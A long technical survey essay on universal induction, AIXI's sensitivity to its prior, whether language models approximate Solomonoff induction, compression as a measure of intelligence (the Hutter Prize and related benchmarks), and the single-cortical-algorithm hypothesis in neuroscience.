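
The choice of universal machine, which is nearly harmless in prediction, can ruin an agent. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved this with what they call a dogmatic prior. (A prior is the set of weights that the agent starts with.)

Suppose an agent can pull lever A, which pays 0.1 at every step, or lever B, which pays 1, the maximum. The agent gives an initial weight of 0.5 to a hypothesis under which everything works normally as long as it pulls A, but any other action leads to zero reward forever. It gives an ordinary universal mixture a weight of 0.025. After normalising, these weights are about 95 and 5 per cent. The agent therefore calculates that pulling B is worth at most 0.05, while pulling A is worth 0.1 once it has learned what A pays, so it pulls A forever.

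Experience never corrects the mistake, because both hypotheses predict the same payments from A and the agent could distinguish them only by pulling B. A pure predictor does not have this problem. Each new symbol tests all its hypotheses, whatever the predictor does, so a bad prior causes only a limited number of errors.

The theorem covers any computable policy that keeps earning more than some small amount. With a suitable prior, AIXI would guess only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, which is worse than chance. Leike and Hutter also constructed a prior under which an agent with a finite lifetime rates all actions equally. Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which limits the length and running time of programs, has a similar weakness. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a prior that prevents it from taking any action.

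These results also undermine Shane Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which measures an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. AIXI scores highest by construction if the test and the agent use the same universal machine. With different machines, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has another supposed merit of AIXI: no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

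Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their machines are unnatural choices, but it is hard to define a natural one. Requiring a short translation to and from some reference machine does not exclude the bad ones. In the lever example, programs for the reference machine need only about 5 extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine, and the translation in the other direction is short if the favoured policy is simple. The requirement also leaves open which reference machine to use. Markus Müller tried to define natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution.

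Tor Lattimore designed a variant of AIXI that explores enough for its average performance to approach the best possible, whichever machine it uses. To do so, it must sometimes take actions that, by its own calculation, are probably very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, since every policy is equally good once it cannot escape.

AIXI is therefore universal in a weaker sense than Solomonoff's predictor. Leike and Hutter conclude that it is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of universal Turing machine. Wolpert made a similar point about learning in general, that success depends on how well the learner's built-in preferences fit the world. For an agent, no amount of experience is guaranteed to correct a bad fit.

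### Do language models approximate universal induction?

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland think that today's leading AI systems roughly perform Solomonoff induction. One argument for this is that training can reward it. Suppose a training program draws a task at random, generates a sequence from it, and trains a network to predict each next symbol. The predictor with the lowest possible loss weighs all the tasks by how often they occur and how well they fit the sequence so far. If the tasks are programs, and short programs occur more often in the right proportion, this predictor is Solomonoff's.

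In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the output of randomly generated programs. Their results suggested that networks can learn general prediction strategies from such data. According to Li and Teng's summary in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a 2026 article on algorithmic compression by Genewein and colleagues treats this work as part of a broader account in which a network trained to predict learns to compress data by approximating a weighted average over the processes that could have produced them.

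Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, made the stronger claim that lowering an ordinary language model's training loss approximates M. They argued that a trained model can be part of a program that prints a given text, with the model supplying the probabilities and a short code correcting its guesses. The better the model predicts the text, the shorter the code and the larger the program's weight in M.

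Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reply that this establishes only a lower bound. Programs built around the model contribute some of the weight of a text, and all other programs contribute the rest. For example, a model that has to guess each digit of π needs about 3.3 million bits for a million digits, but a program of a few thousand bits can calculate them. Nearly all the weight then comes from programs other than the model's, however much training has improved the model. In a later version, Wan and Mei explicitly assume that the two quantities are close.

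The more general objection is that the training loss is lowest when the model reproduces the probabilities in its training data, whatever they are, and does not refer to programs or their lengths. If a network trained on the output of random programs acquires a preference for short programs, the preference came from the data. Zenil and colleagues claim only that the loss does not guarantee that a network will learn something like universal induction, not that it never could. That seems correct, but it answers only the strong claim.

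They also reported how well 26 versions of open language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, predicted sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The benchmark was a simple method that predicts each digit from how often it has come up so far. A Solomonoff-style mixture that gives this method a tenth of its weight assigns any sequence at least a tenth of the probability that the method does, so it can never fall more than log<sub>2</sub> 10, or 3.32 bits, behind. After 24 digits, on the sequence where each model did worst, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the simple method, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

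The 3.32-bit figure assumes that the mixture gives the simple method a tenth of its weight. A mixture that gave it a thousandth could fall 10 bits behind and still have a guarantee. Over 256 digits, the three best models settled at about 7 to 13 bits behind, as such a mixture would, while the three others measured at that length kept falling further behind. The researchers restricted the models to three digits and discarded the probability that they gave to other tokens, which for one model was as much as 83 per cent of the total. Some of the results also changed when the researchers put spaces between the digits. The measurements are decent evidence that many smaller models lack the guarantee on this task, but they provide little evidence about the largest models or ordinary text.

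Another of their experiments produced a result that fits poorly with Solomonoff's principle. The researchers gave several predictors the first 16 bits of a sequence and tested them on the next 64. A mixture of candidate programs that favoured shorter ones got 65 per cent of those bits right, while a mixture that weighted all the candidates equally got 75 per cent. A small network trained on the 16 bits alone got 54 per cent. In this test, having the right programs available mattered more than preferring short ones, though the researchers had picked sequences with ambiguous beginnings.

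Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, points out a different mismatch. Solomonoff's predictor starts afresh on each sequence, while a language model carries over what it learned from a whole collection of texts. Joining the texts into one long string does not quite solve this, because their order might add information. Young's version keeps a weight for each of many universal predictors and adjusts the weights after every text. He proves that its total excess error on a collection is limited by the complexity of the process that produced the collection, so the average error per text falls towards zero as the collection grows. This extends the ideal to training but does not show how close real models come to it.

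### Small training gaps and rare environments

Even a network that came very close to the ideal on average could do badly in particular cases. Li and Teng measure closeness by the training gap η, the number of bits by which the network's expected loss over a whole sequence exceeds the lowest possible loss. The ideal predictor's total squared error in an environment of complexity K is of order K. For a network with gap η, the bound is of order

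K + η · 2<sup>K</sup>

With a gap of 0.01 bits, and leaving out constant factors, the two terms compare as follows.

| Complexity K | First term, K | Second term, η · 2<sup>K</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 10,486 |
| 30 | 30 | 10.7 million |

At K = 20, the second term is more than 500 times the first. Training would have to reduce the gap to about 0.00002 bits to bring the second term down to 20 as well.

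A simple construction proves that errors this large can occur. Suppose a certain opening string has a probability of about one in a million under the training mixture but always occurs in one particular environment. Now suppose a predictor matches the ideal one except that, after this opening, it tosses a coin to predict each of the environment's next 10,000 or so symbols. Each toss adds at most one bit of loss, and the opening is so rare that the average loss rises by no more than 0.01 bits. In that environment, however, the predictor guesses blindly for 10,000 steps. Li and Teng show that infinitely many environments allow errors of this order.

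If each environment counts in proportion to its share of the training mixture, the same gap adds at most 0.007 to the average error. A model can therefore have an excellent average score and still fail badly in a rare environment, and neither its training loss nor a broad benchmark would reveal the failure.

The figure of 10,486 calls for caution, because the theorem shows that some predictor with a gap of 0.01 does this badly, not that gradient descent would produce it. Rarity also matters more than complexity. In the general form of the bound, the second term is η divided by the environment's share of the training data, and K appears only because a universal prior gives complex environments tiny shares. Writing Python code, for example, is complicated but common in the data that language models learn from.

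This also suggests a remedy, though only for rare cases that somebody has thought of. If developers devote 1 per cent of the training data to an important but rare family of tasks, the bound on the extra error for that family is of order 6.6 + 1, however rare the family was before. Li and Teng see this as a reason to use targeted sampling and synthetic data, and to mix some of the original data into fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use.

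### Agents that plan with an approximate predictor

A planning agent makes the problem worse, because its choices determine which predictions matter. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends the analysis to this case. For infinitely many environments, the extra error can be of order κ · η · 2<sup>K</sup>, where κ is the largest factor by which the agent's policy makes any situation more likely than it was in training. If an agent takes some course of action 100 times as often as it occurs in the training data, the 10,486 in the example becomes about a million.

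The two kinds of rarity do not always multiply. If nothing the agent has observed distinguishes the rare environment from the common ones, only κ matters. But a planner tends to make κ large. Where the model has seen little data, some of its predictions will be too optimistic, and a planner that searches for the highest predicted reward will tend to choose the actions with those predictions.

Suwandi also bounds the error in the agent's estimate of a policy's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error is at most the probability of entering a situation that is more than c times as likely under the policy as it was in training, plus √(c η ln 2 / 2). With η = 0.01 and c = 1, the second term is about 0.06. With c = 100 it is 0.59, which leaves almost no guarantee.

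This matters for safety proposals that rely on an ideal predictor. In one, Golden Handcuffs by Ebtekar and Cohen, the agent's own estimate of future reward determines when a mentor takes over. Suwandi shows that with a cautious enough threshold, the agent never skips a handover that the ideal agent would have made. But how cautious the threshold must be depends on what has happened so far. After a series of events that had a probability of 1 in 1,000 in training, the possible gap grows from 0.01 bits to 10. The estimate is therefore least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where a mentor would probably be most useful.

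## Intelligence as compression

Solomonoff's predictor is incomputable, but a computer can measure how much a program shrinks a file. In 2006 Marcus Hutter based a public contest on this measure, the Hutter Prize, which pays people for compressing part of Wikipedia. The questions and answers in the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* explain the theory behind it. Hutter thinks a formal definition of intelligence needs only two key concepts, compression and utility maximisation, and that other aspects of intelligence, such as creativity, analogy and language, are "emergent phenomena".

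Intelligence as compression is a theory at the objective level. It specifies what an intelligent system should minimize, the length of a full description of its data, but not how.

### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

Suppose a sender and a receiver share a predictor that assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. A symbol with probability *p* has a code length of −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so a symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a symbol with probability 1/4 takes two. The table shows how many bits the message AAABAACA, in an alphabet of A, B and C, would take with each of four predictors.

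| Probabilities of A, B and C | Bits for the six As | Bits for the B and the C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 12.7 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| 3/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.2 | 13.3 | 13.5 |

The third predictor matches the actual frequencies and needs the fewest bits. The fourth correctly treats A as common but gives it such a high probability that the two unexpected symbols make its total worse than guessing evenly. Arithmetic coding turns such totals into real files. It narrows an interval between 0 and 1 in proportion to each symbol's probability, then sends a number from the final interval. For long messages, this takes only a couple of bits more than the total (Greene, 2026, *Compression and Intelligence*).

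Pretraining reduces a language model's loss. As He (2026) points out in *tufazip*, once the division of a text into tokens is fixed, the sum of the model's losses in bits is the ideal compressed length of that text. Pretraining a language model therefore trains a compressor, even if no one ever uses it to write a compressed file. This much is undisputed, but there is disagreement about whether very good compression requires intelligence.

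To argue for that claim, Hutter deletes twelve words from a sentence about web documents. A program that only matches strings can guess that two of the missing words are "HTML" and "XML", because they came before "documents" earlier. Guessing "represented" requires some grammar, and guessing "two" requires counting the items that follow. Only someone who knows markup languages would guess "attribute values". Each kind of understanding makes more words predictable and so saves bits.

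The savings vary greatly from one skill to another, though. Suppose a one-gigabyte text contains 10,000 hard yes-or-no questions with their answers, and a model goes from guessing to answering them all correctly. It saves 10,000 bits, or 0.00001 bits per byte. A small improvement in predicting commas could easily save more. A low code length shows that a model has found a lot of structure, but gives little indication of which structure.

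Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a more general argument in his 2023 talk *An Observation on Generalization*. A very good compressor that receives a large body of text and the data for a separate task will exploit whatever the two have in common. If the task's data take 60 bits alone but 40 bits after the text, the text has helped by 20 bits. The ideal compressor, which finds the shortest possible program, would get all the help the text can give. Sutskever suggested that training a large neural network approximates this ideal. That step is an analogy, and nobody has shown how close the approximation is. The claim that language models perform Solomonoff induction has the same problem.

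### The Hutter Prize

Hutter Prize contestants compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia dump from March 2006, and must be able to restore it exactly. An entry's size includes both the compression program and the archive, which must unpack itself without other input. Each program may use 10 GB of memory and no graphics processor, and has about 50 hours on the organisers' test machine. The award is €500,000 multiplied by the fractional improvement over the previous record, with a minimum improvement of 1 per cent. Winners must publish their source code, and the public has at least 30 days to comment before the organisers pay.

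The size of the program counts because otherwise somebody could submit an empty archive and a one-gigabyte "decompressor" that contains the whole file. Hutter prefers this rule to the usual practice of testing a model on data kept out of its training, because text from the internet repeats itself and the test data may also appear in the training data.

From 2006 to 2017, contestants compressed enwik8, the first tenth of enwik9, for a tenth of the prize money. The records below come from the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, and the bits per byte are calculated from the totals.

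| Date | Entrant and program | Total bytes | Bits per byte | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **enwik8 (100 MB)** | | | | |
| March 2006 | Mahoney, paq8f | 18,324,887 | 1.466 | starting point |
| September 2006 | Rhatushnyak, paq8hp5 | 17,073,018 | 1.366 | €3,416 |
| May 2007 | Rhatushnyak, paq8hp12 | 16,481,655 | 1.319 | €1,732 |
| May 2009 | Rhatushnyak, decomp8 | 15,949,688 | 1.276 | €1,614 |
| November 2017 | Rhatushnyak, phda9 | 15,284,944 | 1.223 | €2,085 |
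| **enwik9 (1 GB)** | | | | |
| July 2019 | Rhatushnyak, phda9 | 116,673,681 | 0.933 | starting point |
| May 2021 | Margaritov, starlit | 115,352,938 | 0.923 | €9,000 |
| July 2023 | Kumar, fast cmix | 114,156,155 | 0.913 | €5,187 |
| February 2024 | Orav, fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | 0.901 | €6,911 |
| September 2024 | Orav and Knoll, fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | 0.886 | €7,950 |

On the larger file, the record fell by 5 per cent in about five years, close to the 1 per cent a year that Hutter had expected at best. In April 2026 fx2-cmix still held the record, and the next winner needed a total below 109,685,197 bytes. One of the newer entries, *cmix-obias*, builds on Ibrahim Marcouch's cmix-lex, which builds on fx2-cmix. It adds a small pretrained correction network whose weights take up 23,002 bytes.

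Claude Shannon estimated that English text contains 0.6 to 1.3 bits of information per character. At the lower figure, a person might in principle compress enwik9 to 75 MB. This is only loosely comparable with the record, because about a quarter of the file is tables, links and other markup.

The winning programs rely on context mixing. Many small predictors each estimate the next bit from a different part of the preceding text, and a mixer gives more weight to those that have recently been more accurate. *fx2-cmix* also processes the text before compressing it, and its listed changes include reordering the articles. The rules allow this kind of tailoring to a single file. In *The Hutter Prize*, a lecture on the contest, Fraser (2026) doubts that a better score means a more intelligent program. He observes that winning systems often exploit formatting and Wikipedia's conventions, and that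 nobody knows whether they learn meaning, grammar or just layout. In his view, a deeper model of meaning does not save enough bits to offset the space it takes up.

James Bowery, one of the organisers, claimed some foresight for the contest when he announced the February 2024 award. In *Kaido Orav's fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!* (2024), he wrote that the winners had "predicted the next token" since 2006, long before it was fashionable. The prize did adopt early the objective that language models now use. But its winning programs look nothing like a language model, and the foresight would be stronger evidence for the theory if the people who built language models had taken the objective from the contest.

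### Why large models cannot win

In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, Gwern Branwen argues that the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years, and blames its rule about program size. The rule stops cheating, but it also shuts out large models, where AI has been improving.

His example is a model that is one terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits on every byte of text. One terabyte is 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, so the larger model and its compressed text take up less total space only after 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, or 800 terabytes, of text. On the one gigabyte of enwik9, the same saving per byte is 1.25 MB in total, so a model that grows by more than that to achieve it makes the score worse. A model larger than 110.8 MB could not beat the record even if it predicted the whole file perfectly.

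Hutter himself recommends getting around the rule by submitting an untrained network, whose source code is short. The network predicts a piece of the file, the compressor encodes that piece, and the network then trains on it before predicting the next one. The decompressor starts from the same initial weights, recovers each piece in turn and repeats exactly the same training, so the submission doesn't need to include the trained weights. In his 2023 talk *Compression for AGI*, the researcher Jack Rae used this argument to defend large language models as compressors. He counted the loss a model accumulates while it learns plus the length of the training code. By that measure, a huge network can be an excellent compressor if it learns quickly.

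The size rule therefore excludes only models that arrive already trained. The hardware limit excludes large networks that learn as they compress, and Hutter concedes that such networks are too slow for enwik9. He defends the limit by arguing that the prize should reward ideas, not whoever can afford the most computation. He also wrote that he would be thrilled to see a winning algorithm excel at some AI task when given a thousand times the resources. No winner has yet become such a system. Developers succeeded by nearly the reverse route, starting with methods that use a lot of computation well.

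Gwern would replace the size rule with a test on text that does not exist yet. Contestants could train on any public version of Wikipedia, then predict the following month's or year's edits within a fixed computing limit. Everyone would receive the current champion's predictions, and only improvements on them would score. This might measure something closer to understanding of the world, because predicting which facts will go out of date takes more than knowing how prose is usually written.

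### The benchmark without hardware limits

Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, a sister contest, ranks programs on the same file and also counts the size of the decompressor. It sets no limits on hardware or running time and offers no prize money.

In March 2026 the leader was nncp, a Transformer by Fabrice Bellard that learns as it compresses. It compressed the text to 107,261,318 bytes, against 108,244,767 for cmix, the best context-mixing program. On the first 100 MB alone, cmix did better, with 14.6 million bytes against 14.9 million for nncp. The Transformer apparently needed more text to learn enough to overtake cmix.

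The program tufazip, written by He, reduced the total to 105,388,353 bytes in September 2026. It uses a Transformer with 163 million weights, which would take up about 326 MB at two bytes each, three times the size of the whole compressed result. To avoid storing them, He trained a smaller network in advance and compressed it to 4.33 MB. Copies of two of its layers provide the starting weights for all twelve layers of the large network, which then learns from the file itself. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that compression takes about a week on two Nvidia B200 GPUs, and decompression takes just as long.

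Even so, tufazip ranked only second when He submitted it, and by late November a dozen programs could beat it, all of them hybrids that combined a neural network with other methods. On this file, a mixture of methods does better than a Transformer alone, though Transformers are clearly useful for text compression.

Twenty years of work on a single objective have produced programs that combine many predictors, which counts against the hope that a single objective will lead to a single mechanism. These programs look more like Minsky's collection of separate tricks than like one elegant algorithm. A defender of that hope could reply that one gigabyte is very little text and that a single large network would probably win on a much larger file, as the change in rankings between 100 MB and 1 GB suggests.

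### Language models as compressors, and compressors as language models

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) tested pretrained models. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, supplied the probabilities for arithmetic coding. The table gives the compressed size of enwik9 as a percentage of the original, first excluding the model's size and then including it at two bytes per weight.

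| Compressor | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights, trained on enwik8 | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion weights | 11.3 | 211.3 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |

The Hutter Prize record holder, fx2-cmix, reaches 11.1 per cent with the size of the program included. The largest Chinchilla model's 8.3 per cent is a quarter smaller, but that excludes the model itself. Including it makes the result more than a thousand times larger than the record. Chinchilla's training data also included Wikipedia, so memorised text may have helped it reach 8.3 per cent, which Hutter's rule guards against.

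The results on other kinds of data are harder to explain by memorisation. The same model, trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their size, compared with 58.5 per cent for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for the audio format FLAC. This is decent evidence that learning to predict text produces something more general than knowledge of text, at least a good ability to pick up patterns from a short stretch of new data.

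Later work has reduced how much the model adds to the compressed size, but has not eliminated it. Tsai (2026) compressed enwik9 to about 18 per cent of its original size with the model included and no further training, well behind the prize-winning programs. Bellard's *ts_zip* uses a small pretrained model with 169 million weights. Without counting the model, it compresses enwik8 to 13.8 million bytes, better than nncp, but enwik9 to 135 million bytes, much worse than nncp. Pretraining helps less as the file gets longer, while nncp keeps learning from the file.

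In theory, a compressor can also be turned into a predictor by appending each possible next symbol to the text, compressing each result, and treating the symbol that gives the shortest file as the most likely. Delétang and colleagues tried this with gzip, and the text it generated was poor. A Japanese article, *gzipを言語モデルにしてみたら何が見えたのか* (technews, 2026), describes a later attempt that primed gzip with Shakespeare. The program produced plausible speaker names and fragments of words, but no coherent sentences.

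One reason is that gzip rounds file sizes to whole bytes. A byte is eight bits, which corresponds to a factor of 256 in probability, so if one letter is 50 times as likely as another, gzip may well give both the same size. The later experiment got better results by comparing continuations several bytes long, over which the differences could add up. Another reason is that gzip looks for repeated strings only in the previous 32 kilobytes and so misses most of what makes a text predictable.

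This asymmetry is less damaging to the theory than it may seem. gzip predicts badly largely because it compresses badly, and it needs nearly three times as much space for enwik9 as the best programs. Context-mixing compressors predict each bit explicitly, so there is no need to infer their predictions from file sizes. The experiments do show that the equivalence applies to ideal code lengths, and that a practical program can lose most of the useful information when it rounds them.

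### Does better compression mean higher benchmark scores?

Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the theory directly in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They measured how many bits per character about 30 public language models from different organisations needed to compress recent text, chosen to limit the chance that the models had seen it in training. They then compared the results with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, programming and mathematics. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the relation was close to a straight line, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each of the three areas.

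The result is impressive because the models differed in size, design and training data, but it does not show that better compression causes higher benchmark scores. Larger models trained on more text improve at both, so a correlation would appear even if a third factor caused both improvements. The correlation also depended on choosing suitable text, such as code for the programming benchmarks. A single code length for all purposes would be closer to what a master-algorithm theory needs.

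Huang and colleagues also restricted the study to base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages that turn them into assistants. They excluded fine-tuned models on the grounds that these are no longer general-purpose compressors of text. This limit matters because developers now train the strongest models with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which can raise a model's score in mathematics while leaving its predictions of ordinary prose unchanged or worse.

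Tools separate compression from test scores in a simpler way. Giving a model a calculator or a program for running code leaves its weights unchanged, and so its code length on any fixed text, but can raise its scores a lot. The setup a model runs in can matter as much. The ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive reasoning puzzles, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard test setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, so no single measure of compression could predict both scores.

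The near-linear relation is therefore good evidence about what pretraining achieves. For a finished system that reasons at length and uses tools, code length is probably still some evidence about the pretrained model underneath, but it cannot rank such systems by itself.

### CompressARC: compression without pretraining

Large language models combine the compression objective with enormous amounts of data, so their success does not show how much the objective contributes. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, a system that solves ARC-AGI puzzles without any pretraining data. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, designed the ARC-AGI family of tests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply that rule to another grid.

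CompressARC works on each puzzle separately.

1. It starts with a network of 76,000 random weights that has never seen any other puzzle.
2. Gradient descent adjusts the network and its input so that it reproduces the grids in the puzzle. The loss estimates a code length: the bits needed to specify the input, plus the bits needed to correct the network's mistakes.
3. The network also outputs a grid for the missing answer. Nothing in the loss refers to that grid, but a short description of the known grids tends to capture the rule, and the rule then fills in the answer.

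CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary gaming GPU. It solved about 34 per cent of the training puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles and 4 per cent of the harder ARC-AGI-2. It learns nothing from one puzzle to the next, so the training puzzles gave it no unfair help, although Liao and Gu could look at them while designing the network.

This may be the cleanest evidence for the compression theory, because minimising code length on a handful of grids was enough to find rules that people regard as requiring insight. But Liao and Gu designed the network to treat rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike, which suits the way people make ARC puzzles. Wolpert's point about built-in preferences applies here too, because the designers supplied some of the knowledge that would otherwise have come from pretraining.

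The 4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 was a respectable score in 2025, when Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models, scored 3 per cent. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 per cent, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes. Astra's developers also began with an objective equivalent to compression, so the gap between 4 and 95.8 per cent is evidence only against the hope that this objective would be enough without vast amounts of data, computation and further training.

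## One cortical algorithm: from Mountcastle to the Thousand Brains Project

While compression theories give an intelligent system a goal and leave its machinery open, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle started with the machinery. In a 1978 essay, he proposed that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that makes up most of the human brain, repeats one basic circuit across its whole surface. Visual cortex would then differ from auditory cortex mainly because its signals come from the eyes instead of the ears.

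The repeated unit is the cortical column, a vertical group of cells that runs through the layers of the cortex. In the 1950s Mountcastle lowered electrodes into the cortex of cats. Cells directly above and below one another tended to respond to the same kind of stimulus, such as pressure on the skin or the movement of a joint, while cells a fraction of a millimetre to the side might respond to another. Most of the neocortex also has six layers, with similar types of cells and similar connections between them. A repeated circuit would help explain how the human cortex expanded so quickly in evolution, since growth would need only more copies of it. A small genome could also encode such a circuit easily.

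The Thousand Brains Project, a research group that builds software on this idea, credits Mountcastle with the stronger view that the mammalian brain gets its power from reusing columns. Similar anatomy cannot establish this view, because two areas could look alike under a microscope and still compute different things. Better evidence comes from experiments that give one area another area's input.

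### The rewired ferrets

Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT rerouted visual signals to the auditory cortex in ferrets. Ferrets are born with very immature brains, so a surgeon can redirect nerve fibres before the normal connections form. The researchers removed the input from the ears to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. Fibres from the retina grew there instead, and the auditory thalamus then sent visual signals to the auditory cortex along its usual connections.

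In normal visual cortex, each cell responds best to edges at a particular angle. Cells that prefer the same angle sit together, and around certain points the preferred angles turn like the vanes of a pinwheel. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found the same arrangement in the auditory cortex of four rewired ferrets. Individual cells were as selective about angle as those in normal visual cortex, but the map was much less orderly, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre against 4.5 in normal animals. The long-range wiring had also changed. A dye injected at one point marked about 12 patches of connected cells in both rewired and visual cortex, but only about 4 in normal auditory cortex. The patches in rewired cortex were larger and less regular than those in visual cortex.

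A second experiment tested what the animals experienced. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the design. The researchers rewired only one side of the brain and trained each ferret to go one way when light reached the normal side and the other way when it heard a sound. They then showed the ferrets a light that reached only the rewired side, and the ferrets went the way they had learned for light. Because they had only two options, this shows that the signal was more like light than sound to them, though it might still have differed from ordinary vision.

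The animals could also tell coarse stripes from finer ones through the rewired pathway, but they could not see stripes as fine as they could through the normal one. *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1992) had already reported that the rewired cells responded more weakly than cells in visual cortex and to larger areas of the scene. Sur said in Bioprocess Online's *Ferrets Provide Information on Plasticity of the Developing Brain* (2000) that other areas could take over from a lost visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice".

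These experiments are strong evidence that input shapes cortical circuits, and weaker evidence that all cortex runs one algorithm. Both areas are primary sensory cortex, which leaves out the regions for movement, planning and language. The disorderly maps might reflect crude surgery or properties of auditory cortex itself. The cortex might also contain several innate programs, with the input determining which one a region uses. Ferrets have evolved to see, so giving one of their brain regions visual input cannot rule this out.

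A sense that no ancestor had would be a better test. Blind people have learned a primitive kind of vision from a device that stimulates the tongue, and some use parts of their visual cortex to find their way by clicking and listening to the echoes. But touch and the ability to locate sounds are old, so even these cases are not entirely new to the brain.

### Evidence for more than one circuit

The cortex is less uniform than brief descriptions suggest. In monkeys and humans, the primary visual cortex has more than twice as many neurons under each square millimetre as most other areas. Motor cortex has almost no fourth layer, which receives most of the input from the thalamus in sensory areas. Cells in the prefrontal cortex have several times as many connection points as similar cells in visual cortex. Columns also vary between species. Mice have cells that respond best to edges at particular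 angles, but these cells are scattered rather than grouped as in cats and ferrets, and mice still see reasonably well.

The genetic evidence is mixed. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues at the Allen Institute sorted more than 20,000 cells from two distant areas of mouse cortex by the genes they used. The areas shared nearly all their types of inhibitory cells, which dampen nearby activity. But most types of excitatory cells, which carry signals from place to place, occurred in only one area.

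Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean proposed in *Science* in 2014 that the cortex instead uses a varied set of computational building blocks, much as a computer chip has a set of basic instructions. One block might pick the strongest of several signals, another hold a value in memory, and another control where information goes. Regions would combine these blocks differently, so their computations could vary even if the tissue looked fairly uniform. This is close to Minsky's view of the mind, with a limited stock of parts.

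A defender of Mountcastle can treat all these differences as different settings of one circuit. That may be right, but nobody has specified how much the settings can vary before the circuit counts as a different one. Without that limit, the anatomy can't refute the hypothesis or give it much support.

### From one circuit to one learning rule

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who helped found the Google Brain team, thought the rewiring experiments suggested that a single learning program might be able to learn to see or to hear, as the same brain tissue can. Engineers at the time designed separate features by hand for images and speech, and Ng told his students that a general method might replace them all. His version moved the theory from the mechanism level to the procedure level.

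In 2012 Ng and colleagues at Google trained a network with a billion connections on ten million unlabelled still images from YouTube, and one of its units came to respond to cats. Their training method soon fell out of favour, but gradient descent now trains transformers on text, images and sound with fairly small changes. This supports the general expectation that machines can use one learning rule for many kinds of data. It shows little about the cortex, because there is still no clear evidence that brains use backpropagation.

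Jacob Cannell's 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* extended the idea to the whole brain. A universal learning machine, in his sense, starts with a weak preference among possible programs, a simple reward system and a general learning algorithm, and it acquires nearly everything else from experience. In the brain, the cortex would supply general-purpose modules. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep inside the brain, would act as a kind of central processor that routes information between them. Cannell put the learned share of the adult mind at 99.999 per cent, almost the reverse of Zador's emphasis on innate wiring. (Steven Byrnes later built safety arguments on a similar view of the cortex.)

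One of Cannell's arguments for the one-algorithm hypothesis undermines his case. He reported that many different learning algorithms develop features like those of the cortex when trained on suitable sensory data, and called this a "computational proof" of the hypothesis. But if many algorithms produce the same features, we cannot infer from the features which one the cortex uses, or whether every area uses the same one.

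Cannell's forecasts did better. Following Robin Hanson, he expected advanced AI to owe its abilities mainly to vast amounts of content and computation, with new architectures as minor additions. That describes the following decade fairly well, although the transformer, which appeared two years later, was more than a minor addition. He also expected human-level AI around when artificial networks matched the brain's count of neurons and synapses. In 2015 a single GPU could train a network with about 10 billion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion. By 2025 the largest openly released language models had about a trillion weights and could already do a wide range of intellectual work. Cannell was right that human-level AI could arrive surprisingly soon, and he may have set the required size too high, though the comparison is very rough because a weight is not equivalent to a synapse.

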